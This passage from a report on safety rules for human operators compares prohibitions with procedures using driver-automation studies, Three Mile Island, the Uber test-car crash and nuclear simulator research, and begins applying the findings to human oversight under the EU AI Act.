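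More than 80% of the people who were offered the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and they were more likely to report using this training than the video or the flip-book. The study did not measure whether any of the training improved people's driving. The researchers also chose a quiet route and safe places for each message, which would be hard to do for every driver on every road. Still, a message that arrives during the task seems more likely to get attention than one people have to look for beforehand.

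A car can also display a role reminder whenever the driver switches a system on. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested this idea on 37 employees of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute who did not work in automotive engineering. They watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems, from cruise control to a car that needs no supervision. Nineteen participants saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode", and most of their displays also showed a reminder such as "Please supervise and correct". The other 18 saw names in the style of car advertising, such as "Pilot Cruise", and no reminders.

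People who saw the descriptive names and reminders correctly answered 73% of the questions about their role, compared with 50% for the others. They were also better at identifying whether they or the car was responsible for the driving (68% against 53%). But they were not reliably better at identifying which activities, such as watching a film or taking a nap, the system allowed (53% against 44%). The participants did not drive, and the study can't separate the effect of the names from that of the reminders.

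The weak result on activities is a reason to consider prohibitions, because someone can understand that they must supervise the car and still not know whether they may read a message. Czupi and Shi cite a 2022 comparison by Tinga and colleagues that also supports this. A display of the tasks that drivers must or may do gave people a clearer idea of which activities were allowed, while a display of the system's reliability was easier to understand and use overall. A plain rule such as "Do not read or type while this system is on" would tell drivers what is prohibited without requiring them to reason about their role, but neither study tested whether drivers would obey it.

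### Practising the steps of a takeover

The closest thing to a procedure in this research is a training programme for cars with more advanced automation, which let drivers look away until the system asks them to take over. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, trained 48 new drivers in three equal groups. The first learned only how to operate the system. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third was taught all of this and also practised the steps of a takeover.

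Both groups with the fuller training looked back at the road and took over faster than the first group. Practising the steps also led to smoother steering, fewer long glances away from the road and a lower sense of workload. Trust in the system did not differ between the groups, so the researchers suspect that the improvement came from skill.

The programme combined written steps with practice, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of written steps alone. Responding to a takeover request also suits a procedure, as restarting the Cessna's engine does, because the request signals exactly when to begin, whereas a driver watching a partially automated car gets no such signal.

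### What carries over to prohibitions and trained operators

The poor results for limitation lists don't show that prohibitions would fail. A driver who has read "Lane keeping may fail when markings fade" still has to recognise the situation and work out what to do. A prohibition such as "Do not look at your phone while lane keeping is on" specifies what to avoid, and drivers can tell that it applies without judging the condition of the lane markings. In that respect, the phone crashes in the role video are closer to a prohibition than the 41 limits are. The video's benefit is therefore weak evidence for bans on the operator's actions. The lapses in the tunnel give reason for caution about bans that depend on the state of the machine or the road.

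The participants were ordinary drivers, and even those who had used the systems were not trained to supervise them. Experience with the systems may make such guidance less useful. In the dashcam study, drivers who had never used the systems became better at telling when to take over, whichever video they saw, while those with experience did not reliably improve. But owners in the survey knew no more about the limits than anyone else, so this result may not mean that experienced drivers need less guidance.

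Aviation has had the same trouble with long lists. DeGuzman cites a 2019 paper by Casner and Hutchins, who note that airlines first tried to teach pilots about automation by adding text to their manuals, which was impractical because pilots could not easily learn and remember so much. Pilots would probably have similar trouble with a long list of prohibitions. Professional safety drivers in test cars, such as the one in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, would be a better group for testing short lists of prohibitions, but none of these experiments included them.

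## Accident evidence: Three Mile Island and the Uber test-car crash

Accident reports cover trained operators doing their real jobs, a group missing from the driving experiments. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, licensed operators obeyed a ban in a rare situation where obeying it was dangerous. In the Uber crash, a trained safety driver broke a sensible ban, and her employer seldom checked whether drivers were following it.

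### How the reactor lost its water

In a reactor of this type, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The reactor's own water is so hot that only high pressure keeps it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, controls that pressure. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high. Early on 28 March 1979, the valve opened as it should and then failed to close.

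| Time | What happened in the plant | What the operators saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pumps supplying the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down | The first of about 100 alarms sounds |
| 3 to 8 s | Pressure rises, the relief valve opens, and the reactor shuts down automatically | Nothing unusual for a turbine shutdown |
| 13 s | The relief valve should close but sticks open | A panel light indicates that the valve's power is off, so they assume it has shut |
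| 2 min | Pressure drops sharply, and two injection pumps start automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute | The water level in the pressurizer keeps rising |
| 4½ min | Injection falls to under 100 gallons a minute | They stop one pump and cut back the other |
| 5½ min | The reactor's water starts to boil | The level rises further, and they start draining water from the system |
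| 1 h 13 min to 1 h 40 min | Steam shakes the pumps that circulate the reactor's water | They stop these pumps to protect them |
| About 2 h | The top of the core is above the water and heating up | Radiation alarms sound |
| 2 h 22 min | The leak stops | They close a backup valve |
| About 3 h 20 min | Injection resumes at full flow for 18 minutes | They restart the injection pumps |

The pressurizer filled while the reactor was losing water because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor turned to steam, which took up more room and pushed the remaining water into the pressurizer. The operators had no gauge showing the water level around the core, so they judged it from the pressurizer, which looked full.

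The reactor had shut down, but radioactive material in the core was still producing heat. About 32,000 gallons, over a third of the reactor's water, escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The injection pumps had been adding roughly three times that much before the operators cut them back. Derivan (2014), in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, accepts the usual view that the accident would have had no serious consequences if the crew had left the pumps on. Derivan, who had been a shift supervisor at a similar plant, blames the crew's training for what they did.

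### A rule that was usually right

Operators say that the system "goes solid" when the pressurizer fills with water and loses its steam cushion. Water compresses far less than steam, so in a solid system a small change in temperature or volume can make the pressure jump and may damage the equipment. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators cut back water injection because they feared going solid and had learned to keep the pressurizer at a set level.

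Derivan says that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, taught operators to "never let High Pressure Injection pump you solid" and failed them in its certification exam if they did. The rule worked for most leaks. When water escapes from a pipe, the pressurizer's level and pressure fall together, and a recovering level shows that injection has replaced the lost water. But the rule was wrong for a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, where the level rises as the pressure falls. Derivan compares the crew to someone trained on a driving simulator that rewards the wrong response to a skid, who then drives on real ice for the first time.

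The rule was a prohibition, but it forbade an outcome that operators could prevent only by acting, so in practice it worked as a one-step procedure for cutting injection when the level got too high. The accident is therefore poor evidence that procedures are safer than prohibitions. The manufacturer believed that level and pressure would always move together, and any procedure based on that belief would have led to the same mistake.

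The crew also had written procedures that could have saved the reactor, but these failed for a different reason. One listed a temperature of 200 °F in the relief valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open. Another called for closing the backup valve at 130 °F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the temperature there was often close to 200 °F in normal operation. When it reached about 230 °F during the accident, the shift supervisor attributed this to leftover heat from the valve's brief opening. The plant had run above the 130 °F limit for so long that the crew no longer treated the reading as a warning, much as Rasmussen expected would happen with limits set far from the real danger.

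### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. On 24 September 1977, the steam generator lost its water supply, the relief valve stuck open, and the crew turned off injection as the pressurizer filled. After about 20 minutes Derivan, the shift supervisor, worked out what was wrong, and the crew recovered without serious harm. They had more time than the crew at Three Mile Island because their reactor had been running at about 9% of full power, compared with 97% at Three Mile Island.

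Derivan recalls that even after the crew understood why the level was so high, they were reluctant to restart injection because of the level reading and their training. This fits the fourth prediction, that a prohibition makes operators slower to take a safe action it forbids. But the evidence is one man's recollection after 37 years, he has an interest in defending the decision, and there was no crew without the rule to compare with his.

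His claim about the training has better support. In November 1977, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox suggested new guidance on when operators should stop injection. After talking to the training department, a colleague named Walters replied that the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly given their training. He added that he and the department assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak. Walters wrote this more than a year before Three Mile Island, so he could not have been trying to explain away that accident.

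The manufacturer had other chances to correct the rule. The President's Commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants using the manufacturer's reactors before the accident, and that the manufacturer had not told its customers. In April 1978, an engineer at another power company sent the manufacturer a report asking how operators might respond to a rising level and falling pressure. The manufacturer took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to the companies running its reactors.

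Derivan objects that the Commission still listed operator error as the fundamental cause. Whoever deserves the blame, about a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice because they were following their training. This shows, much more strongly than one crew's mistake would, that trained operators will follow a firm ban even when other instruments contradict the reason for it.

### Four versions of a new ban

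The operators at Three Mile Island had overridden a safety system that was working correctly, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved quickly to ban such overrides. The NRC took three weeks to settle on the exceptions.

The NRC issued the first version of this instruction in *Bulletin 79-05* (1979), dated 1 April, four days after the accident. It told owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety systems "without sufficient cause". This would probably not have stopped the crew at Three Mile Island, because they thought the system was about to go solid (fill completely with water) and had been trained to treat that as sufficient cause.

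On 5 April, in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the regulator removed the exception. Operators were not to override automatic safety systems at all. The same bulletin set out when they could stop high-pressure injection that had started because of low pressure. They had to keep it running until one of two conditions held:

- both low-pressure injection pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes;
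- high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water entering and leaving the reactor was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point at the current pressure.

If operators stopped injection under the second condition and could not keep the 50-degree margin, they had to start it again.

The crew at Three Mile Island would have failed both tests. They cut back the pumps after about two and a half minutes, and by six minutes the water leaving the reactor was boiling, so they had no margin below boiling. They could have checked the margin without knowing that the relief valve was open. An operator can read the temperature and pressure, look up the boiling point at that pressure and subtract the temperature from it, even with a wrong idea of what has broken.

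The unconditional ban on overriding safety systems lasted 16 days. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), dated 14 April and addressed to owners of Westinghouse reactors, told operators not to override safety systems unless their continued operation "will result in unsafe plant conditions". On 21 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) gave Babcock & Wilcox plants the same exception, explaining that the earlier version had not taken account of the strength of the reactor vessel. Injection forces cold water into a hot steel vessel under high pressure, and too much of it can threaten the vessel.

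### What makes an exception workable

On its own, "unsafe plant conditions" is hardly clearer than "sufficient cause". The crew at Three Mile Island believed that a solid system was unsafe, so they could have cut injection under either wording. An exception that relies on the operator's judgement fails when that judgement is wrong. The later versions were better because they came with criteria for stopping injection.

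The choice of reading matters too. The danger at Three Mile Island was that the water around the core would boil away. The pressurizer level was only an indirect sign of this, and a leak in the wrong place made it misleading. The margin to boiling is a much more direct measure of the danger. The customer-database rule about backups also relies on an indirect sign, as the PocketOS case showed.

When an exception to a rule depends on a measurement, operators need an instrument that displays it. On 17 April, a committee advising the NRC recommended giving operators a constant display of how close the reactor's water was to boiling. Operators could already work this out from temperature and pressure readings, but they had to use steam tables, which is hard to do with 100 alarms sounding.

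By this stage the prohibition "Do not override the injection pumps" had largely become a procedure, with a list of conditions to check before stopping the pumps and a step to take if the margin disappeared. The NRC also told Westinghouse plants to write procedures for recognising a stuck relief valve and closing its backup, and to instruct operators not to make decisions from a single reading when others could confirm it. The NRC evidently saw no need to choose between procedures and prohibitions, and the new emergency procedures that plants adopted over the following years went further in the same direction.

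### The new rules in use

Events at North Anna, a Virginia plant with Westinghouse reactors, soon exposed a weakness in the new rules. On 25 September 1979, low pressure in the pressurizer started injection automatically, according to Anderson and Marsh (1979), who investigated for the NRC. A valve had stuck open on the steam side of the plant, which probably cooled the reactor's water and made it shrink. This shrinkage lowers the pressure even when the reactor has no leak.

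Four minutes later, the level and pressure were roughly normal again, and the crew turned off one of the two injection pumps. After another minute, the relief valves began opening repeatedly to hold down the pressure. The crew may have left the second pump running because the April criteria required 20 minutes of injection. If so, a rule written after a relief valve stuck open was causing relief valves to open repeatedly. A valve could stick each time it opened, so the NRC had advised Babcock & Wilcox plants in April to use these valves as little as possible.

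Another of the April rules did not last the year. The NRC had concluded that the crew at Three Mile Island damaged the fuel by stopping the pumps that circulated the reactor's water, so it told plants to keep at least some of those pumps running after injection started. Schwencer, an NRC branch chief, noted in a letter about North Anna that a further NRC bulletin on 26 July set new requirements for the pumps. By September, North Anna's procedures required the crew to stop all the pumps after injection on low pressure, and the crew did so.

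Hale and colleagues observed that regulators tend to ban whatever people did in the last accident. The rule on circulating pumps shows the risk of doing this before anyone has worked out the right action. A quick ban may still be worth having when other plants could soon have the same accident, but it needs a review date.

### The phone ban at Uber

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main evidence on the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

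The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber relied mainly on the operator in the driver's seat to respond in an emergency. It had programmed the software to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually.

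That person was a trained operator who had completed a three-week course that included practice with dummy pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. She had since supervised the car on this route 73 times and received a reward for good performance. Her instructions included a physical procedure, keeping her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. They also banned using a phone while operating the car, with dismissal as the stated penalty.

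The ban was very easy to apply because it named one act and required no judgement about the machine or the road. Nobody has suggested that obeying it could have caused an accident. It also addressed the right error. The operator streamed a television show throughout the drive and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

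The NTSB describes this long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency may explain why she felt safe looking away, but her attention did not simply drift during the trip. She put the phone in place about 15 minutes before setting off, and the show was playing before she reached a public road. She later told investigators that the phone had been in her purse, which suggests that she knew about the ban. A better explanation of the rule would therefore probably have made little difference, because she needed a reason to expect that somebody would notice if she broke it.

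### How Uber checked compliance

A camera in the car faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Uber told the NTSB that it made occasional spot-checks, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, but it could not document how often. Through these checks, Uber found 18 operators who had broken the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

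Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made recording simpler. The NTSB criticised this decision because the second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the first to pay attention.

The change must also have weakened enforcement of the phone ban. Uber relied on operators to report each other's violations, and most of its video checks followed such reports. Once operators worked alone, nobody else was in the car to report them. The tablet also gave them a legitimate reason to look away from the road occasionally. The operator in Tempe said she had been attending to it just before the crash, though its records showed no interaction.

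When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Operators now sign the phone policy as a separate document; before the crash, it was part of a longer booklet they did not sign for. The NTSB welcomed these changes but gave no figures on whether phone use fell. The chime and the second person seem likely to do more than the signature because they can interrupt a violation in progress.

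Changing the car could have helped without relying on the operator. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during self-driving tests, partly because the radars of the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path across the road. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that a standard safety feature could have backed up the phone ban. Uber later solved the interference problem and left Volvo's system on.

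### What accident reports cannot count

Neither accident shows how often such bans prevent harm. Suppose operators would use their phones on 300 of every 1,000 shifts without a ban and on 50 with one. The ban would prevent five-sixths of the phone use, but every remaining phone-related crash would involve someone who had broken it. Anyone who read only the crash reports would therefore conclude that the ban never worked.

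The rule against filling the pressurizer raises the same difficulty. It may have prevented damage at other plants many times, but nobody would have investigated those cases. The enormous harm the rule could do in one situation was reason enough to change it, but the accident does not show whether operators would have been safer in general without any such rule.

Uber's figure of 18 violators doesn't show how common phone use was either; the true rate could have been very low or very high. The company mostly checked people who had already been reported, and it kept no count of the checks that found nothing. Its Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators, and there were test cars in four other places.

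Uber could have estimated the share of shifts on which operators used a phone by watching a random sample of the videos it already had. Repeating this after it removed the second operator, and again after it installed the chime, would have given some idea of how much each change affected phone use.

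## Simulator studies of nuclear crews following emergency procedures

Unlike accident investigators, researchers with a simulator can put many crews through the same emergency and watch both those who cope and those who don't. The most useful simulator studies come from nuclear power, where operators are licensed, train regularly for emergencies and work from very detailed procedures. In these studies, crews that followed their procedures more strictly tended to do worse when an emergency took an unexpected turn.

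### From naming the fault to reading the gauges

In 1979 nuclear crews used event-based emergency procedures, which required them to work out what had gone wrong and then open the procedure for that fault. A crew that didn't realise a valve had stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, had no reason to open the procedure for a stuck valve. The industry replaced these with symptom-based procedures, which set out how to respond to certain readings whether or not the crew knows the cause.

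Suppose a tube bursts in a steam generator, so that radioactive reactor water leaks into the clean water that drives the turbine. With event-based procedures, someone has to recognise a burst tube from falling pressure and a few alarms, and if that person guesses wrong, the crew follows the wrong steps. With symptom-based procedures, the crew starts with the same general procedure after any emergency shutdown. They check whether pressure in any steam generator is falling out of control, then whether there is radiation in the steam lines, and then in the reactor building. If there is radiation in the steam lines, they go to the steps for a burst tube. Meanwhile, one crew member keeps checking that the plant's vital functions, such as cooling the core, are working. If one fails, the crew switches to the steps for restoring it, whatever the cause.

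The plant owners' group behind the most widely used set of these procedures says that the operator "responds to the changing states rather than controlling the plant" (quoted in Massaiu, 2016, *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*). Edward Frederick, one of the operators at Three Mile Island, said after the accident that no operator should ever face a situation that an engineer had not analysed beforehand.

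The engineers still did not anticipate some situations. On 14 March 1993, a steam generator tube burst at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The crew reached the check for radiation twice, and the monitors showed no alarm either time. Their training had encouraged strict compliance, which reinforced their decision not to go back and repeat the check. Eventually they realised what had happened and entered a different procedure on their own initiative. This gave them another chance to diagnose the fault, and they brought the plant to a safe state.

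### What the procedures left to the crew

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) examined how often crews have to think for themselves in this way. The study used the training simulators at two plants, with up to 11 crews of four or five people at each. Some crews worked shifts together, and others were administrative staff keeping up their licences. Each plant ran its own versions of two emergencies, a hidden leak and a loss of cooling, which gave 38 cases to analyse. The researchers filmed the crews and looked for anything a crew did that no step in the procedures had called for.

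In the hidden leak scenario, reactor water escaped into a low-pressure cooling system. The early symptoms looked like an ordinary leak inside the reactor building. At one plant, the crews reached a step that told them to identify and isolate the leak but not how to do so. All 11 crews got out the plant's piping diagrams. Eight found an explanation that accounted for all the symptoms, two concluded that there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea that something was wrong with the cooling system. Ten crews considered closing a valve that might stop the leak. Six closed it immediately and four waited, three of them because no procedure told them to close it.

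Even a simple check could require judgement. To detect a broken steam generator, one step required crews to check whether pressure in all the steam generators was "stable or increasing". A crew that answered no had to go back to the start of the procedure. For six of the 11 crews, pressure was falling at this step, but only because they were cooling the plant themselves. Five of the six called the pressure stable and carried on. They had been trained to do this, but they first had to satisfy themselves that the cooling explained the whole fall.

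In the loss-of-cooling emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply. While the crews were trying to restore it, a relief valve on the pressurizer failed to close fully, although the panel showed it as closed. The procedures did not help with this second fault. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, the same combination that had misled the crew at Three Mile Island. At one plant, five of eight crews worked out that steam was leaking from the pressurizer, and four of them closed a backup valve. The other three never identified the leak, though one of them noticed all the main symptoms.

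In each scenario at least one crew, or about 10%, misjudged the fault. Roth and colleagues concede that crews who followed every step mechanically would still have prevented severe damage to the core, but only after letting conditions get much worse. The study shows that even licensed operators with very detailed procedures sometimes have to diagnose a fault for themselves. Because the researchers designed the emergencies to be difficult, it can't show how often procedures are inadequate in real ones.

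### Right steps at the wrong time

At the other plant, the procedures did contain instructions for the hidden leak, but eight of the nine crews had no authorised way to reach them. A step in the general leak procedure sent crews to these instructions if there was radiation in a neighbouring building. Six crews got to this step before any radiation had appeared there, and when it did appear, no rule sent them back to it. Two others took a different route through the procedures and never got to the step.

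Other crews had to find their own way around the procedures:

- Two crews found themselves going back and forth between two procedures, noticed the loop, and looked for a way out.
- A misworded step would have sent one crew to the procedure for a burst tube precisely because there was no sign of one. An operator spotted the mistake, and the shift supervisor agreed to ignore the step.
- Crews who had restored the water supply had to return to an earlier procedure, where some of the steps would have cut it off again. Most recognised this and skipped them.

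Events in an emergency may not follow the fixed order of steps in a written procedure, so a crew can pass a step too early. A prohibition avoids this problem because it isn't tied to a place in the sequence. For example, "Do not rule out a burst tube on one radiation check" would have applied at Palo Verde from beginning to end. However, someone has to remember a prohibition while doing other things, whereas the crew reaches a numbered step by following the procedure. Symptom-based procedures are already designed to address this by listing, on a separate page, some conditions that the crew must keep in mind throughout.

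### Strict crews and flexible crews

The Halden laboratory in Norway has a full simulator of a pressurized-water reactor, the type used at Three Mile Island. Massaiu's 2016 review covers three studies there with working crews:

- 14 crews from one Swedish plant, in four scenarios;
- five crews from three American plants, in three scenarios;
- six crews from the same Swedish plant, in four scenarios.

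In one emergency, modelled on Palo Verde, the 14 Swedish crews faced a burst tube without the usual radiation signals. Nine crews departed from the written route to reach the right procedure. In this and another difficult scenario, most crews that made their own decisions succeeded, while those that followed the procedures to the letter failed, typically because they ran out of time. Some people in the industry attributed the departures to Sweden's relaxed attitude to procedures, so the laboratory invited American crews, who have a reputation for strictness.

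The American crews differed widely. One was so worried about doing anything the procedures did not mention that it searched back and forth through them for permission to switch off some heaters. Others switched them off without hesitation. Massaiu lists 13 things that crews did or discussed on their own initiative during a leak that the procedures could not stop, and reports how the same crews managed late in a loss-of-cooling emergency:

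| Crew | Plant | Own initiatives during the leak (out of 13) | Minutes relying on emergency injection for cooling | Cooled the reactor vessel too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | 57 | No |
| 2 | A | 11 | 96 | No |
| 3 | A | 3 | 137 | Yes |
| 4 | B | 1 | 118 | Yes |
| 5 | C | 11 | 73 | No |

The two crews that showed the least initiative relied on emergency injection the longest, and they were the only ones to cool the vessel too much. This isn't strong evidence, because there were only five crews. Even if initiative made no difference, these two crews would have relied on injection the longest about one time in ten by chance.

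The researchers had also designed these emergencies so that following the written steps literally would cause trouble, which makes the strict crews' difficulties less surprising. But these crews also did worse in other ways, with avoidable releases of radioactivity and smaller safety margins. One crew sent someone to measure radiation but did not open the valves needed for the measurement, because it was waiting for a condition in the procedure. It then forgot about the valves and missed a chance to correct its diagnosis. Strict crews were not reliably faster at the main actions either.

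### Plant practice or crew skill?

Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. Relaxing a plant's policy should help if the policy makes its crews rigid, but it could make things worse if weak crews are clinging to the procedure because they don't know what else to do.

Crew 3 came from the same plant as crews 1 and 2 and presumably worked under the same policy, yet it showed far less initiative, so something about the crew itself must have mattered. Crew 4 was the only one from its plant, so its own habits cannot be separated from its employer's.

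In the study of six Swedish crews, the researchers counted every deliberate action that the current procedure step did not call for. About 60% of these actions had a good effect on plant safety. Crews that departed from the procedures more often did not perform better or worse overall, but better-rated crews tended to have a higher share of successful departures. This suggests that skill affects how well departures turn out more than how many a crew makes. However, all six crews came from a plant with a flexible approach to procedures, so perhaps none followed them strictly enough to do much harm.

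The researchers traced the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents. Simulator training usually covers about the first hour of an emergency, when the written guidance is most detailed, so crews get little practice with the later stages, when they have to decide more for themselves. After Three Mile Island, American plants added an engineer to each shift partly to give an independent view, but in simulated emergencies the engineer often helps the crew follow the procedures instead. Relaxing the rules without changing the training would therefore be risky.

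Massaiu (2018), in *Naturalistic decision making in process control*, proposes an explanation for how skilled people get stuck. A crew that is "narrowing" attends only to what the current step mentions, while a crew with a "holistic view" considers what caused the situation and where it is heading. Both are useful, but a crew that stops to discuss the wider situation can lose its place in the steps. A crew gets stuck when it needs the wider view, fails to form one, and goes back to reading steps literally.

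Massaiu and a colleague applied this model to 74 critical decisions by four crews dealing with burst tubes. Almost every time a crew went to a wrong procedure, the crew was stuck in narrowing and the written guidance was loose, for example because it called for a judgement about a trend. But the researchers had picked the four crews with the most difficulties. They also classed a crew as stuck partly because it was struggling, so some of the link between being stuck and making mistakes is true by definition. The finding is still a useful warning that a vague step followed literally can be worse than a precise step or an open invitation to think.

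### Students who had to follow the procedure

Random assignment should reduce the problem of skill by giving both groups a similar mix of strong and weak people. Takahashi, Karikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental Study on the Effect of a Procedure Under Unexpected Situations*, randomly assigned university students who ran a simulated power grid. The students had to match supply from wind, solar, a battery and a fuel cell to demand, and shut down each source once a day to inspect it.

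All 40 students had a basic manual. Half also received a procedure, with a flowchart for restoring the voltage and a timetable for inspections. The experimenters told them to follow it strictly and corrected them during training if they didn't. Everyone practised until they could handle five kinds of trouble without a blackout. In the test, they faced those five kinds and four new ones that the procedure could not solve.

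The students with the procedure had significantly more blackouts in the new situations. In the familiar ones they had somewhat fewer, although chance could explain this (p = 0.081). They also reported more time pressure in the new situations. Takahashi and colleagues think the students tried the procedure first and had too little time left when it failed. Even in normal operation they kept the voltage less steady than the others, because they waited for it to cross the threshold in the flowchart before they acted. Their results varied less from person to person in normal and familiar situations, and this consistency is one of the main reasons for having procedures.

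Unlike the Halden results, these can't easily be explained by one group being more able. However, the students without the procedure had spent their training inventing solutions, which is good practice for surprises. The students with the procedure may have done worse because they missed this practice, because they were ordered to comply, or because of the procedure itself. The researchers also made sure that the procedure would fail in the new situations. In a plant where nearly every problem is familiar, a small improvement on familiar problems could outweigh a large loss on rare ones, unless the rare ones are catastrophic.

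### Steps with reasons

Takahashi's group had earlier used a similar simulation to compare two kinds of written guidance. Some people received only the steps in order, while others also received an explanation of why each step was necessary. Those given the explanations did better in both unexpected situations and normal conditions. So the remedy for rigid procedures may be to explain them, which is much easier than deciding which steps to remove.

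Explanations can also help operators without much improving their understanding. In a Japanese experiment on a small boiler-type power plant, Matsubara, Gofuku and Sugihara (2016) gave novice operators manuals with either complete or incomplete notes in the remarks column. Complete notes reduced risky operation and missed actions, but operators took longer to finish and understood the task little better. The notes may have worked mainly by reminding operators at the relevant step, which the posters of general rules for trainee operators in the cabin-air simulation could not do.

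The licensed crews who correctly interpreted the check for "stable or increasing" pressure knew that its purpose was to find a broken steam generator. Printing that purpose beside the step would take one line and would help a crew that had forgotten it.

A prohibition can also include a reason. Suppose the rule for the customer database read "Do not approve a deletion unless you have seen a backup that would survive it, because nothing else can bring the records back." An employee would then have grounds to ask where the backup was stored, which nobody asked in the PocketOS case. These experiments tested reasons only in procedures, but a reason seems at least as useful in a prohibition, because someone who knows the prohibition's purpose can tell when following it no longer serves that purpose.

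### When no instruction means no

None of these studies had a group with only prohibitions, but a plant that demands strict compliance forbids its crews to do anything the procedures don't call for. This ban is extremely broad, almost the opposite of a prohibition of a specific error. If strictness itself caused the poor results at Halden, they are evidence against very broad bans but provide little evidence about narrow ones.

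The loss-of-cooling emergency shows that crews may keep to such a ban even when the procedure allows an exception. An early step required crews to block the automatic injection of water into the reactor. It was followed by a caution that they might have to start injection by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions did degrade as steam leaked from the pressurizer, but only one of the eight crews at that plant decided to start injection. Another said it would have done so if closing the backup valve had not worked. In the discussion afterwards, six crews said they had believed they could not act on the worsening conditions until a reading reached a limit in the procedures. Even when the instructor pointed out the caution, crews did not think it applied.

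A company that wants its operators to use their judgement has to give them explicit permission. Words such as "may be required" are too weak for people who have learned to wait for an instruction. "You may start injection at any time if you think the reactor is losing water" would be much harder to misread.

The crews' reluctance also fits the prediction that operators take a safe action later when a rule discourages it. The support is weak, because no comparable crews worked without the rule and waiting was not clearly wrong. Injection would have restored the reactor's water but could have delayed the return of normal cooling. However, few crews showed signs of weighing this tradeoff, which suggests that most were waiting for an instruction in the procedure rather than deciding for themselves.

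## Guidance for people who supervise AI systems today

People who oversee AI systems seldom have anything like the written procedures that nuclear crews have for almost every emergency. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, will give them limited help because it mostly describes what overseers must be able to do and leaves the instructions to the companies that build and use the systems.

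### Five abilities and an instruction manual

The Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in fields such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Overseers normally work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. But the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must supply a system that enables overseers to do five things.

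| Item in Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Nearest form of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Limitation list, with part of a role statement |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output | Error warning |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | None; this takes training or a better display |
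| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Permission |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | None; this takes a working stop button |

The list tells providers what to build, so strictly speaking it isn't guidance for overseers. It doesn't prohibit overseers from doing anything or give them steps to follow. They will see only what the provider and deployer produce from it.

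Item (d) is more useful than it looks, because the Act clearly permits an overseer to refuse the system's output "in any particular situation". In the loss-of-cooling emergency, most of the nuclear crews waited because they thought they had no permission to start injection. However, the Act doesn't help an overseer decide when to refuse.

The European Parliament proposed an amendment under which people should not interfere with a system if that would increase the risks or harm its performance (Laux, 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*). The final text leaves this out. The amendment would have been the only item restraining the overseer, and it would have had the same flaw as the nuclear regulator's exception for "unsafe plant conditions".

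The provider must also write instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the accuracy a deployer can expect, the known circumstances that could reduce it or endanger people, and the measures for human oversight. In effect, the law requires a list of limitations. The instructions must also be both "concise" and "complete", which the driving experiments suggest is hard. A provider worried about liability will presumably choose completeness. Because the instructions are written for deployers, the employee supervising the system may get only a summary of them or may not get them at all.

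### The Act's real prohibitions

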